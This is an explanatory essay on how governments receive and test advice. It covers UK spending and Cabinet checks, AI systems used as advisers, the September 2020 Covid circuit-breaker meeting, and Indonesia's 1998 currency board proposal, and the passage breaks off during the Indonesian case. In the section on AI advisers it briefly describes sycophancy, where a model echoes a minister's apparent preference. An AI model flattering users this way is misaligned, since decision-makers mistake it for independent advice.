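# AI advisers in government decisions and the institutional checks on them

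## How advice reaches a decision, and what checks it

A minister, president or board usually decides a question after other people have gathered the facts, worked out the options and argued for one of them. Most governments also have procedures for testing that advice before it becomes policy. Officials now use AI systems for some of this work, such as summarising documents and drafting briefings, and armed forces use them to help choose targets. How much this matters depends on where in the procedure an AI system is used and which tests its output still has to pass.

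Political scientists use the term "policy advisory system" for the connected people and organisations that advise a government. In *Policy Advisory Systems*, a study of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, Craft and Halligan (2020) include in this system government departments, ministers' political aides, public inquiries, parliamentary committees, consultants, think tanks and international bodies. They object to earlier researchers' description of these advisers as interlocking, because some are in open conflict and nobody guarantees that they will work together.

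Official advice is advice that permanent public servants or statutory bodies prepare through a government's normal procedure. An outside adviser is a person, group or system whose advice reaches the decision-maker without passing through the body normally responsible for it. The term refers to the route the advice takes, not its quality. A distinguished economist who phones a president with advice is an outside adviser, and so is a chatbot the president consults.

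### The path of a spending proposal

Britain publishes most of its rules for government decisions, so a British example is easy to follow. Suppose the education minister wants to help schools replace diesel buses with electric ones, at £30 million a year for five years.

The minister puts the idea to the department, and officials write a paper comparing the grants with other ways of reaching the same aim and with doing nothing. The department's most senior official is also its accounting officer, the person Parliament holds personally to account for the department's money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), the rulebook for public spending, requires the accounting officer to apply four tests. The spending must have legal authority and comply with the rules (regularity), and it must meet the standards of conduct that Parliament expects (propriety). It should achieve the minister's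 aim at good value compared with the alternatives (value for money), and the department must be able to deliver it on time with the resources it has (feasibility). For the largest projects, the accounting officer records the results in a written assessment once the department's finance chief has signed off the draft, then publishes a summary.

Lawyers check whether the minister has the power to pay the grants. A new scheme that will run for more than two years and cost more than £2.75 million a year normally needs a specific Act of Parliament, so the bus grants need one. The *Ministerial Code* (2025), the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, requires the government to consult the Law Officers in good time if a decision is critical and depends on a point of law. The Law Officers are the Attorney General and the other ministers who act as the government's chief legal advisers.

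The Treasury has to consent too. It sends each department a letter setting the amounts below which the department may spend without asking, and it counts the cost of a project over its whole life. If the education department's limit were £100 million, the buses would exceed it, because their whole-life cost is £150 million. Spending that is novel, contentious or likely to have repercussions elsewhere in the public sector needs explicit consent, however small the amount. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), a letter to accounting officers, introduced new guidance on how to interpret those words.

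Other ministers then comment on the proposal, with the transport department covering the buses and the energy department covering how to charge them. This usually happens through a write-round, in which the minister writes to the members of the relevant Cabinet committee. Members should normally have at least six working days to reply, under the *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the government's guide to its own laws and conventions. If letters do not settle the matter, the committee can meet, and members receive the papers 48 hours beforehand. If the Treasury disagrees with the proposal, the paper must record the Treasury's position in words it accepts, and the grants cannot proceed unless Treasury ministers are content or the dispute goes up to the prime minister. The Cabinet Secretariat, the officials who run these meetings, can refuse a paper that falls below standard. They also write the minutes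 and circulate them without clearing them with the chair.

Once ministers have agreed and Parliament has voted the money, the department can pay the grants. The head of the National Audit Office has a right of access to the department's documents and may later report on whether the buses gave value for money, but may not question whether electric buses were a worthwhile aim. The Public Accounts Committee, made up of members of Parliament, can call the accounting officer to a hearing. The government replies to the committee in writing, and departments then report twice a year on what they have done about its recommendations, as *Public spending: the accountability framework* explains. A bus company that believes the scheme broke the law can go to court.

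### Which checks have the force of law

An institutional check is a step at which someone other than the decision-maker can examine, record, delay or refuse a decision. The bus grants went through eight such checks.

| Check | What it can do | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' analysis | Examine, record | A civil service code that statute requires; the minister's duty to weigh the advice comes only from the *Ministerial Code* |
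| Law Officers' advice | Examine, delay | *Ministerial Code* |
| Accounting officer's four tests | Examine, record, delay until the minister gives a written order | Treasury rules |
| Treasury consent | Examine, delay, refuse | Treasury rules; law where an Act demands consent |
| Other ministers' comments | Examine, record, delay, refuse | Custom |
| Parliament's authority to spend | Examine, delay, refuse | Law |
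| Audit and committee hearings | Examine and record, after the event | Law for the auditor, parliamentary practice for the hearings |
| Courts | Examine, and refuse if the decision is unlawful | Law |

Audit, the courts and Parliament's control of money all have the force of law, but most of the testing inside government before a decision rests on custom, or on documents that the prime minister or the Treasury can rewrite. The Cabinet has no legal powers and exists by convention. Officials are not responsible for enforcing the *Ministerial Code*, and the prime minister is the final judge of any breach. An independent adviser can open an investigation after notifying the prime minister, who still decides what follows, even when the prime minister is the one who skipped a step.

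Announcing a revision of the *Cabinet Manual*, the written account of the customs, Starmer (2026) conceded to Parliament as prime minister in June that it had not been updated since 2011 and had become significantly out of date. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that follows Parliament, quotes a letter from the head of the civil service giving early 2027 as the target for a second edition.

Customs can still hold if the people who keep them insist on them, but how far officials will do so is disputed. Yong (2026), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, retells an episode from 2019, when an Act of Parliament required the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to ask the European Union for a delay to Brexit. Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, suggested ignoring the Act. Helen MacNamara, a senior official, warned both men that the civil service would not protect them from the police if they did, and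 Johnson eventually sent the request. Yong is reluctant to see officials as guardians of the constitution, because the primary duty of British civil servants is to support the ministers of the day, and judges the service highly vulnerable to a government that sets out to weaken democratic institutions. The episode is broadly consistent with that view, since MacNamara could cite a statute. An official defending only a custom would have a much weaker basis for such a warning. Some governments try to strengthen the official's position with a dissent channel, a protected route for putting a disagreement before senior decision-makers.

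### Overruling advice and bypassing it

Suppose the accounting officer concludes that the bus grants are poor value because a cheaper scheme would take as much diesel off the road. The minister may go ahead anyway. Ministers answer to Parliament and the voters for policy, and the *Ministerial Code* requires them to give official advice "fair consideration and due weight" along with other advice, but not to follow it. The accounting officer asks for a ministerial direction, a written order to proceed with the spending despite the officer's formal objection. Officials carry out the order once it arrives, and the accounting officer sends the objection and the order to the auditors and to Parliament, and publishes both unless there is a public interest in keeping them confidential. The minister is then responsible for the choice. The direction does not make unlawful spending lawful, and a court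 can still rule against the scheme.

A minister overrules officials by hearing their advice and then, on the record, choosing otherwise. Official advice is bypassed if nobody seeks it, if it never reaches the person deciding, or if no record of it survives.

If a bus manufacturer instead outlines the scheme to the minister over dinner and the minister announces it the next morning, no official will have compared it with alternatives. The accounting officer can still object and the Treasury can still refuse, but they would now have to undo a public promise, when before the announcement they could have improved a draft.

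The dinner is acceptable in itself. Ministers hear from outsiders all the time, and a government benefits when decision-makers can test one source of advice against others, which is called contestability of advice. (Contestability of decisions is a separate idea, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it.) British rules try to bring such conversations back into the normal advice process. An official should be present whenever ministers discuss government business, and a minister who discusses it at a social occasion should report anything significant to the department as soon as possible. Ministers should also generally use government systems for their messages, so that the department has a record. If the manufacturer's claims reach the analysts by one of these routes, the analysts can test them along with the other evidence.

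Craft and Halligan treat bypassing the public service as an ordinary option for governments, along with hiring more political aides or buying advice from consultants. They add that the harm from relying on one source of advice often appears only in the medium or long term, for instance when the civil service has lost the capacity to advise.

The boundary is not always clear. Yong cites reporting that Johnson, also in 2019, asked the Attorney General to withhold from the Cabinet information about the legality of suspending Parliament. One official defended the request as "questionable but not unconstitutional", arguing that Johnson was only briefing the Cabinet, not asking it for a decision. The government was still using its legal adviser, but the request would have avoided Cabinet scrutiny by keeping the adviser's view from the colleagues best placed to question it. The Supreme Court later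 held the suspension unlawful. Cases like this are easier to judge by considering each check separately than by giving a single yes or no.

Officials make mistakes, and the manufacturer's scheme might be excellent, but a bypass removes the chance to find out before the decision. It often also removes the means of working out afterwards who knew what.

### What urgency does

All these steps take time, and in a crisis there may be no time for them. Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, use a standard definition of a crisis as a serious threat to a system's basic structures or values that forces vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty.

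In Britain, HM Treasury accepts that in an emergency every option may carry more risk than an accounting officer would normally tolerate. Sometimes the officer can only establish the scale of the problem and examine why the proposed action should work at an acceptable cost. The officer must still compare the alternatives, including doing nothing. A minister can give a direction orally if it is promptly confirmed in writing. For major emergencies, ministers or officials meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Room, known as COBR. COBR works like a Cabinet committee but has no fixed membership, so someone has to choose who attends.

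In an emergency, fewer people see the proposal, the papers get shorter, and whoever is in the room has more influence. A claim that a lawyer, the Treasury and two other departments would ordinarily check may go straight to a minister who has an hour to decide and no second paper to compare it with. Power also tends to move upwards, as many countries' laws allow, so the adviser may need to convince only one person.

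A government in a hurry drops consultation first, because consultation has to happen before a decision, while audits, hearings and lawsuits can wait. In Britain, consultation is also the check that rests mainly on custom, so the government can legally skip much of its ordinary testing. The remaining checks come after the money has been spent. They depend on an audit trail, which people in a hurry are bad at keeping. An audit trail is a record that lets a later reader reconstruct what advice the decision-maker received, from whom or what, and how it affected the decision.

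### AI systems as advisers

An AI adviser is an AI system whose summaries, assessments or recommendations inform a decision that a person or body formally takes. The definition includes summaries because a minister who reads only the summary does not know what it left out. AI advisers extend a change that Craft and Halligan noted in 2020, when people at the top of government were starting to use Google searches and WhatsApp groups alongside their briefing folders.

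If an analyst uses an AI system to draft the paper on electric buses, the draft still goes to the accounting officer, the Treasury and other ministers. But if the minister asks a chatbot at home whether bus grants are a good idea, the chatbot is an outside adviser, and nobody checks its answer before the minister reads it. Using AI to draft the paper is therefore safer, although less so if the Treasury's reviewer uses the same model to read it, because the analyst and the reviewer might then miss the same error.

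How people respond to advice matters as much as how it reaches them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation when available evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of older automated systems, in aviation for example, missed problems the systems failed to flag and acted on incorrect advice. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an automated recommendation that is better than one's own judgement.

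Sycophancy, by contrast, is a fault in the model, which tends to give the answer the user appears to want at the expense of accuracy. A minister whose question reveals a preference for electric buses may get the same opinion back and mistake it for independent advice.

### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow differ in country, subject and kind of adviser. The same five questions apply to all of them.

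1. Who had access to the decision-maker? Job titles are a poor guide here, especially in a crisis.
2. Which institutional checks applied, and did they rest on law or on custom?
3. How did the advice pass those checks, or avoid them? Overruling and bypassing come apart at this point.
4. What, if anything, brought the checks back? It might be a court or a legislature, or a person inside the government who refused to go along.
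5. What evidence is there on whether the advice was right?

The last of these questions is the hardest to answer. A government that follows advice learns what happened next, but almost never what would have happened otherwise, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the advice was sound. The evidence is also skewed, because inquiries and journalists look for the causes of failures. When a leader ignores the officials, listens to a friend and turns out to be right, there is seldom an inquiry. Well-documented cases therefore probably make bypassing officials look more dangerous, on average, than it is.

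## What research says about competition between advisers

Researchers who study policy advisory systems have learned a good deal about where governments get advice and who controls their advisers, but much less about whether competition between advisers leads to better decisions. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews, case studies and public inquiries, and their main studies do not compare governments that heard several advisers with governments that heard one.

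### Who advises, and about what

Early models treated advice as a kind of market. Universities and statistical agencies produced knowledge, brokers such as think tanks repackaged it for busy readers, and ministers and legislators used it. In 1995 John Halligan, an Australian scholar of public administration, proposed classifying advisers by where they sit and how much control the government has over them. The table below is a shortened version of his grid, as reproduced in *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems* (Craft and Howlett, 2013).

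| Where the adviser sits | Government has much control | Government has little control |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Senior departmental advisers, central strategy units | Public servants with statutory appointments |
| Elsewhere in government | Ministers' offices, temporary policy units, parliaments such as the House of Commons | Permanent advisory units, statutory authorities, legislatures such as the US Congress |
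| Outside government | Companies and charities on contract | Trade unions, interest groups |

The House of Commons is on the left because a British government can normally rely on a majority there, which a US president often cannot do in Congress. An AI tool that a department runs for its own staff would go near the top left, and a commercial chatbot that a minister consults at home near the bottom right.

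Models of this kind assume that governments control insiders more easily than outsiders, and that insiders therefore have more influence. Halligan described the conventional wisdom of the time, which was that a good system needed professional public servants, a political unit (usually the minister's office) and at least one source of a third opinion, such as a central policy unit, all inside government. The Treasury's review of the electric bus grants is this sort of competition, because officials in a second department test the first department's work using the same papers.

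Craft and Howlett, two political scientists in Canada, argue that an adviser's location explains less than it used to because of two trends. The first is externalisation, in which advice shifts to sources outside government, such as consultants, think tanks and charities. The second is politicisation, in which partisan advice grows inside government and displaces advice from neutral public servants.

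Researchers list several possible causes of externalisation, the shift of policy advice from the civil service to outside advisers. Ministers may want more control over a public service that they think has a monopoly on advice. Problems may have become too hard for officials to handle alone. Earlier reforms may have left departments unable to advise in time, or more people may be selling advice. The cause matters if competition is meant to improve decisions. If consultants do work that a department can no longer do, the minister still has only one source of advice.

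Craft and Howlett draw on research in New Zealand by Chris Eichbaum and Richard Shaw, who found that political aides can politicise advice in two ways. An aide can stop officials' frank advice from reaching the minister, or can get officials to slant the advice itself. Slanted advice is probably harder to detect afterwards, because the file will still contain a paper from the department.

Turning to advisers outside government doesn't always make policy advice more political. Craft and Howlett cite Karthik Nachiappan's study of think tanks in China, where governments sought outside advice partly to offset insiders' advice that had come to seem too political.

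In 2012 and 2013, Craft and Howlett proposed sorting advice by its content too. Advice can concern the substance of a policy or the process of getting it agreed and carried out, and it can be short-term or long-term. For example, a statistician's study of school transport is long-term advice on substance, while a party manager's warning that thirty MPs will rebel on Thursday is short-term advice on process. On this view, influence depends more on how well the advice suits the issue than on where the adviser works. Advisers who seem to compete may therefore be answering different questions, and a prime minister's decision to listen to the party manager does not mean the statistician was wrong.

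Halligan later worked with Craft to compare Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In *Assessing 30 years of Westminster policy advisory system experience*, Craft and Halligan (2017) followed five kinds of adviser, from public servants to commissions of inquiry. They argue that the two broad trends hide large differences between countries in the speed, strength and order of change. Their *Policy Advisory Systems*, which draws on more than sixty interviews from 2017 and 2018, treats contestability as one of about a dozen ways such systems vary. It describes contestability of advice as "limited" in the traditional system and "standard practice" in the emerging one, where coordinating all the advice, once routine, has become "highly demanding".

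These labels describe how much competition there is, not its effects. The publisher's summary of the same book, *Advising Governments in the Westminster Tradition*, leaves open whether advice from multiple sources works effectively or is derailed by narrow, partisan agendas with little evidence behind them.

### The arguments for and against competition

Contestability of advice and contestability of decisions are separate checks, and a government can have either without the other. For example, it could hear six rival economists before cutting a disability benefit and still give claimants no right of appeal. Rival advice can change a policy while it is still a draft, whereas an appeal comes later and can correct an error only for people who know about it and have the means to complain. The research in this section concerns competition between advisers.

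British ministers made the case for competition between advisers in their Civil Service Reform Plan of 2012. They wrote that the civil service had "a virtual monopoly on policy development", so that policy often drew on too narrow a range of inputs and faced no rigorous outside challenge before it was announced. A minister who receives only one paper can check whether it is consistent, but has little to compare it with. A second paper exposes the assumptions in the first, and may contain an option that officials ruled out early or never considered. Officials may also take more care if they expect a rival to read their work.

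The first objection to competition between advisers is that it can make policy harder to coordinate. In 1994 Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand political scientist, examined how governments buy policy advice and what limits they meet. A government can create something like a market, with more suppliers and more pressure to give good advice, but its policies often become somewhat less coherent. A consultant hired to study school buses has no reason to ask how the answer affects rural roads or the electricity grid, and someone in government has to reconcile the results.

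Another objection is that a minister who can choose between advisers can pick the one who gives the answer the minister wants. This affects officials as well as outsiders. ANZSOG's *What makes for good policy advice?* (2024), a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government of research by Andrea Migone and Howlett, uses a scheme from the economist Albert Hirschman to describe how advisers can respond when a government ignores them. They can leave, speak up, or stay loyal. Each response has a worse version. Advisers can stay in their jobs but stop trying, keep quiet, or become sycophantic, and then the people in charge no longer get the feedback they need. If officials believe that the minister will respond to unwelcome advice by turning to a friendlier supplier, competition could leave a government with two sources of advice that both agree with the minister.

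The slowest harm is the loss of skill inside government. Marciano and Craft, in *Theorising policy advisory system management*, call governments "dependent" when they turn to outsiders because they lack the resources themselves. Their example is Britain's preparation in 2019 for leaving the European Union without a deal, when departments short of staff spent almost £100 million on outside advice. Such a department also has fewer people who can judge the advice it bought.

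### Britain buys policy advice, 2010-2015

The Reform Plan also created the Contestable Policy Fund, which departments could use to pay people outside the civil service to develop policy on ministers' priorities. Francis Maude, the minister responsible for civil service reform, was its main political sponsor. Diamond's *Externalisation and politicisation in policy advisory systems* quotes an official who recalled that Maude believed "nothing really worked properly in government".

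Diamond, a political scientist at Queen Mary University of London, studied the fund through documents and seventeen one-hour interviews, seven between 2011 and 2013 and ten between 2016 and 2018. The interviewees, all anonymous, included a former Cabinet Secretary (Britain's most senior official), two department heads, two former political aides and several think-tank experts.

The fund paid for eighteen projects in ten departments, with nine projects in its first year, seven in its second and two in its third. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed youth offending teams, the research institute RAND Europe studied psychological wellbeing and work, and the charity YoungMinds looked at mental health services for children.

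The most controversial project concerned the civil service. Maude asked the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, to examine how other countries run their governments and to recommend reforms for Britain. The report cost £50,000, half of which came from the fund. A former Treasury official told Diamond that Maude "did not trust the civil service to do the work".

IPPR's recommendations included giving the prime minister a say in choosing the heads of departments, appointing those heads for four-year terms, and giving ministers larger private offices with a mix of officials, experts and political aides. The prime minister gained a say, but only over candidates the Civil Service Commission had already approved. Five departments tried the larger offices, but the government had dropped the idea by 2015. Ministers sidelined or diluted the other proposals.

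A House of Commons committee found that IPPR had picked features from other countries without understanding what balanced them there, and that nobody had asked IPPR whether the foreign systems produced better government. The former Treasury official thought IPPR had been at a disadvantage from the start, because it was outside the system and did not know how to get a proposal through it.

Diamond concludes that the reforms of these years aimed more at ministerial control than at a wider range of views. The reforms separated the people who design policies from those who carry them out, and ministers may have weakened their own ability to handle difficult problems as a result. Officials lost influence and, according to Diamond, had reason to be compliant if they wanted to keep what was left.

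The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Diamond accepts that the fund had little direct effect, and quotes Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, who found most of its projects hard to distinguish from business as usual. Eighteen small contracts cannot have hollowed out the civil service, so the finding has to rest on broader changes, including budget cuts and a larger role for political aides. Diamond does not measure capacity before and after those changes. He tentatively links two well-known failures, the chaotic introduction of a new welfare benefit and a botched competition to run a railway line, to officials' loss of confidence and skill. Many of the interviewees were current or former officials with their own interest in the subject.

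One interviewee, a former head of the prime minister's strategy unit, rejected Diamond and Maude's shared premise that the civil service once had a monopoly on advice. This person said academics had always moved in and out of government and the parties had their own research departments.

We may learn more from the fund's design than from its results. Suppliers competed for a contract and the winner then wrote the advice, so a minister was not guaranteed two analyses of the same problem to compare. In the IPPR case, the minister deliberately excluded the most obvious rival, the civil service, and the serious criticism came from Parliament and academics after the report was published.

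Gus O'Donnell, a former Cabinet Secretary, preferred officials to commission advice from many people and synthesise it. He worried about outside groups advising ministers directly, because they often had an agenda. His approach would make officials responsible for comparing the advice, but it would also let them decide which outside views reached the minister, which was close to what Maude had complained about. The two men disagreed more about who should judge between outsiders and officials than about whether to consult outsiders.

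### Downing Street, 20 September 2020

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together experts from government, universities and industry and gives ministers a consensus view. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England. In September 2020, as infections were rising again, SAGE advised ministers to consider a "circuit breaker", a lockdown of about two weeks.

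Vallance (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance*, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that Boris Johnson had become increasingly sceptical about new restrictions over the summer. Johnson was interested in Sweden's approach and in the ideas of two Oxford professors, the epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan of the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, who wanted to shield vulnerable people and have few or no restrictions for everyone else. The government's own scientific advisers, Vallance and Whitty, helped to bring in outsiders because they and Dominic Cummings thought it would help if Johnson heard from both professors and from people who disagreed with them.

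The meeting was at 10 Downing Street on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Johnson attended with Cummings, Vallance, Whitty, the Cabinet Secretary and other staff. Five scientists had been asked for a short paper on the same question: "Should the UK Government intervene and if so how?"

- Angela McLean, a government science adviser, compared the latest figures with the worst case that the government was using for its planning. Infections would exceed it within days, she warned, without "immediate, decisive action".
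- John Edmunds, a disease modeller who took part in SAGE's modelling group, wrote that schools and universities could stay open only if the government quickly imposed a very wide package of other measures. He thought the first lockdown had come too late.
- Gupta and Heneghan, by Vallance's account, both argued that Covid was no worse than influenza and that the whole population should become infected, though both suggested that more measures of some sort might be necessary.
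- Anders Tegnell, the Swedish government's chief epidemiologist, answered yes. It was a myth that Sweden had done nothing, he wrote, although most measures of this kind had comparatively little effect and the evidence on them was limited.

Vallance was on one side of this argument, so his summary of the other side calls for some caution. *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta* (2023) confirms at least that Gupta opposed a national lockdown.

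Vallance recalled that nobody at the meeting argued against any further action, and he had the impression that Johnson found the contrary views impractical. McLean told the inquiry that she did not remember Johnson "saying anything" in response to the scientists' call for a circuit breaker, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*, a news report of her evidence. Vallance remembered Johnson and Cummings asking some questions.

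The government chose milder measures. Four days later it made pubs and restaurants close at 10 p.m., which Vallance and Whitty did not expect to stop the growth in infections. On 12 October Johnson announced three tiers of rules, with the strictest for areas where the virus was spreading fastest. The government did not consult SAGE about the tiers before they took effect, but it told Vallance and Whitty, who wrote to the Cabinet Secretary on 9 October. They thought two approaches might work: strong measures in the worst areas until the end of winter, or very strong measures for two to four weeks. They warned that the minimum rules for the top tier were too weak for a short shock and would end too soon to work as a long-term policy. They repeated the warning two days later. A second national lockdown began on 5 November.

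Johnson mostly overruled the official scientists rather than bypassing them. Vallance had "no doubt" that the decision-makers understood the advice. The tier system came closer to a bypass, because SAGE as a group never examined it beforehand. The duty to weigh official advice comes from the *Ministerial Code*, and no law required Johnson to send the plan to SAGE. The policy probably changed because infections rose, not because of any institutional check.

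Vallance's evidence to the inquiry suggests that economic and political objections did more than Gupta and Heneghan to turn Johnson against a circuit breaker. Vallance said that the Chancellor and the Treasury opposed further restrictions at the time, and he believed that Johnson was under significant pressure from his own MPs. He also noted that not all the economic arguments counted against restrictions, because a widespread epidemic does economic damage too. The five papers on 20 September were all by scientists, and the economic and political objections did not get the same side-by-side test.

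### What the Covid Inquiry concluded, and Cummings's reply

Heather Hallett, chair of the Covid inquiry, published her report on government decision-making on 20 November 2025. According to the summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), ministers must weigh many factors and do not always have to follow scientific advice, but they must clearly understand their reasons for rejecting it and the possible consequences. The summary criticises Johnson for repeatedly changing his mind in September and October 2020, and for adopting restrictions that SAGE had warned were unlikely to work.

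Whether the official advice was right is harder to establish. The chair's statement, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, suggests that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it. Vallance did not think a circuit breaker alone would have prevented a second lockdown, because other measures would have had to follow. On 21 September he had warned the public that if cases kept doubling every week, there would be more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. Many people attacked the figure as alarmist, but by 14 November the average was 443 deaths a day.

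The BBC reported that Cummings declined to respond to the inquiry's findings before publication, then accused it of "rewriting history". He wrote that scientists and other experts "were completely wrong" on most of the big questions at the start of the pandemic in early 2020. According to him, they advised the government to do almost nothing and to avoid serious restrictions because they expected the country to reach natural herd immunity by September.

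The strongest argument for letting outsiders in is that if the official experts share a mistake, a government that listens only to them will repeat it, even if it follows the proper procedure. Cummings was defending his own record, but parts of the inquiry's report support him. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, quotes Edmunds's admission that SAGE's modelling group was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". Its members were unsure whether ministers would accept such radical measures, so they spent too little time on them in early March. Advisers had therefore narrowed the options before any minister saw them. A rival who did not share these doubts about what was politically acceptable might have proposed lockdown sooner.

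Hallett also describes how Vallance and Whitty chose the first members of SAGE, largely from people with experience of earlier emergencies. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint experts who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told her that two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that its advice was less robust as a result.

In September, however, Cummings sided with the official scientists. Vallance recalled him arguing on the day of the meeting for either stronger measures at once or a series of circuit breakers. This is consistent with Cummings's earlier position if outsiders are consulted to test official advice, since they can be useful without being right more often than officials. Vallance told the inquiry that by the autumn, with better data and the experience of the first wave, he was much more confident about what the virus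 was doing than he had been between January and March. A challenge to the experts was more likely to reveal a serious error in the spring, when less was known about the virus.

Heneghan and Cummings took opposite sides in the lockdown debate, but both think the official advice got too little scrutiny. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) object that the inquiry found mistaken scientific assumptions without asking why official advisers had failed to challenge them.

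### When competition is likely to help

None of these studies of policy advisory systems tested when rival advice improves decisions, but together with the British cases they suggest three conditions.

Competing advisers need to see the same evidence and answer the same question. Without shared evidence, a decision-maker cannot tell whether two advisers disagree about the facts or know different facts. The papers of 20 September addressed the same question, although Vallance found that they varied in detail and in how specific their proposals were. IPPR had a harder task because it could see the workings of the system it was advising on only from outside.

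Competing advisers should also have to answer each other. Before the September meeting, people in Downing Street could use Sweden as an argument for doing very little. Tegnell then explained in person what Sweden had done, and Vallance thought this dispelled some of the myths. A minister who hears advisers one at a time misses such corrections, and the last one to visit has an advantage. Hallett wants dissenting voices in advisory groups to guard against groupthink, and recommends an open register of experts whom the government can call on in an emergency. But these exchanges need a limited number of people. Whitty warned her that including every possible group would leave those present less opportunity to debate the science.

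Finally, the advice and the response to it have to be on record. SAGE published its minutes, and Vallance and Whitty put their objections to the tier system in writing, so a later reader can see that the government had the warning before it acted. The record of informal discussions is much poorer, partly because many WhatsApp messages have disappeared. Even some official advice is hard to trace in Wales. Hallett found that Public Health Wales has no comprehensive record of what it told the Welsh Government in the first months of the pandemic. Formal advice notes began only on 12 October 2020.

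## Indonesia, 1998: a visiting economist and the currency board

In February 1998 an American economist, Steve Hanke, advised President Suharto of Indonesia privately, at the president's home, whereas the outsiders who advised Boris Johnson in September 2020 did so in front of the government's own scientists. For a few weeks Suharto seemed ready to replace Indonesia's central bank with a currency board, a much more restricted institution. He gave up the plan after the country's foreign lenders objected.

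### The fall of the rupiah

In mid-1997 Indonesia's economy looked healthy. It was growing fast, inflation was about 5%, and the central bank, Bank Indonesia, had been building up its foreign currency reserves. Thailand devalued its currency in July, and investors who had misjudged Thailand began to pull money out of its neighbours. In August Indonesia began letting the market set its exchange rate. The rupiah fell from about 2,000 to the dollar to about 14,000 in a few months, according to the political scientist Tom Pepinsky.

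At those rates, a company that owed $1 million needed 2 billion rupiah to repay it before the fall and 14 billion afterwards. Many companies owed dollars. The evaluation office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, found that just before the crisis, private borrowers owed foreigners $33 billion in short-term debt, one and a half times the country's reserves.

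The government turned to the IMF in October 1997 and agreed to change a long list of policies in return for loans. One of the first changes, closing 16 insolvent banks, backfired. The government protected deposits in those banks only up to 20 million rupiah, then about $5,000, so people with larger deposits in other private banks withdrew them. Bank Indonesia lent the banks newly created rupiah to keep them open. McLeod (2014), in *The ill-fated currency board proposal for Indonesia*, argues that this lending financed the run on the rupiah, because the banks passed much of the money to companies in the same business groups, which used it to buy dollars.

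On 15 January 1998 Suharto signed a second agreement with the IMF, which required him to end trading privileges that had enriched his family and friends. The rupiah kept falling and reached 13,600 to the dollar on 26 January. Food prices were rising, riots were breaking out, and a presidential election was due in March. Suharto believed he had done his part, and he wanted something that would work quickly.

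### How a currency board works

A central bank can create money when it chooses. It can lend new rupiah to a struggling bank, and it can promise a fixed exchange rate without holding enough dollars to maintain it.

A currency board gives up that discretion. It exchanges local money for a foreign currency at a permanently fixed rate, and it must hold enough foreign currency to cover all the local money it has issued. It does not lend to banks or the government, so it issues new rupiah only when someone exchanges dollars for them.

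The board has to cover only base money (notes and coins plus the deposits that commercial banks keep at the board), not the much larger sums in customers' bank accounts. Suppose the rate is 5,000 rupiah to the dollar and the board starts with $10 billion. Companies then twice convert 5 trillion rupiah from their bank accounts into dollars.

| | Board's reserves | Notes and coins | Banks' deposits at the board | Customers' bank deposits |
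|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 billion | 40 trillion | 10 trillion | 300 trillion |
| After the first conversion | $9 billion | 40 trillion | 5 trillion | 295 trillion |
| After the second conversion | $8 billion | 40 trillion | 0 | 290 trillion |

Each time, the companies' banks pay the board in rupiah, the board pays out $1 billion, and 5 trillion rupiah of base money disappears. The remaining 40 trillion is still fully backed, because at 5,000 to the dollar it is worth exactly $8 billion.

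The board can't run out of dollars while anyone still holds rupiah, but the banks are now in trouble. Their customers have 290 trillion rupiah on deposit, and the banks have nothing left at the board to pay for more dollars. They can call in loans, or offer interest rates high enough to persuade people to deposit cash or bring dollars back into the country. If neither works quickly enough, they stop paying, because a currency board, unlike a central bank, cannot lend them new rupiah.

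### From the president's house to the G-7

Suharto's usual advisers had lost much of their influence before Hanke arrived. The IMF's evaluators write that by late 1997 the economic team "had all but lost access to the President", who had ordered an interest rate cut that the team did not carry out. In December he replaced four central bank directors, according to a news report archived by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (APSN 1997).

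Hanke, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had advised several governments on currency boards, most recently those of Bulgaria and Bosnia. In an account for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, he recalls that Suharto himself, rather than the central bank or the IMF, invited him in February, wanting a second opinion on the IMF's program. They talked night after night at the president's private residence, and Suharto made him a special counsellor.

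The Christian Science Monitor's *How an American Helped Spark a Tense IMF-Indonesia Feud* reported that Hanke was also vice chairman of a Canadian currency-trading firm that had profited from bets against the rupiah. Hanke replied that he had been open with the president about this work and took no pay for advising governments.

The press reported the talks on 3 February, and by 11 February the rupiah had strengthened to 7,050. That day a headline in a Jakarta newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying that Indonesia would adopt the system. Djiwandono, the central bank governor at the time, cites the report in his memoir *Bank Indonesia and the Crisis* (2005) as evidence that the leaders of parliament supported the plan. Most of Suharto's own economists opposed it, according to McLeod, as did their advisers at the IMF and the World Bank.

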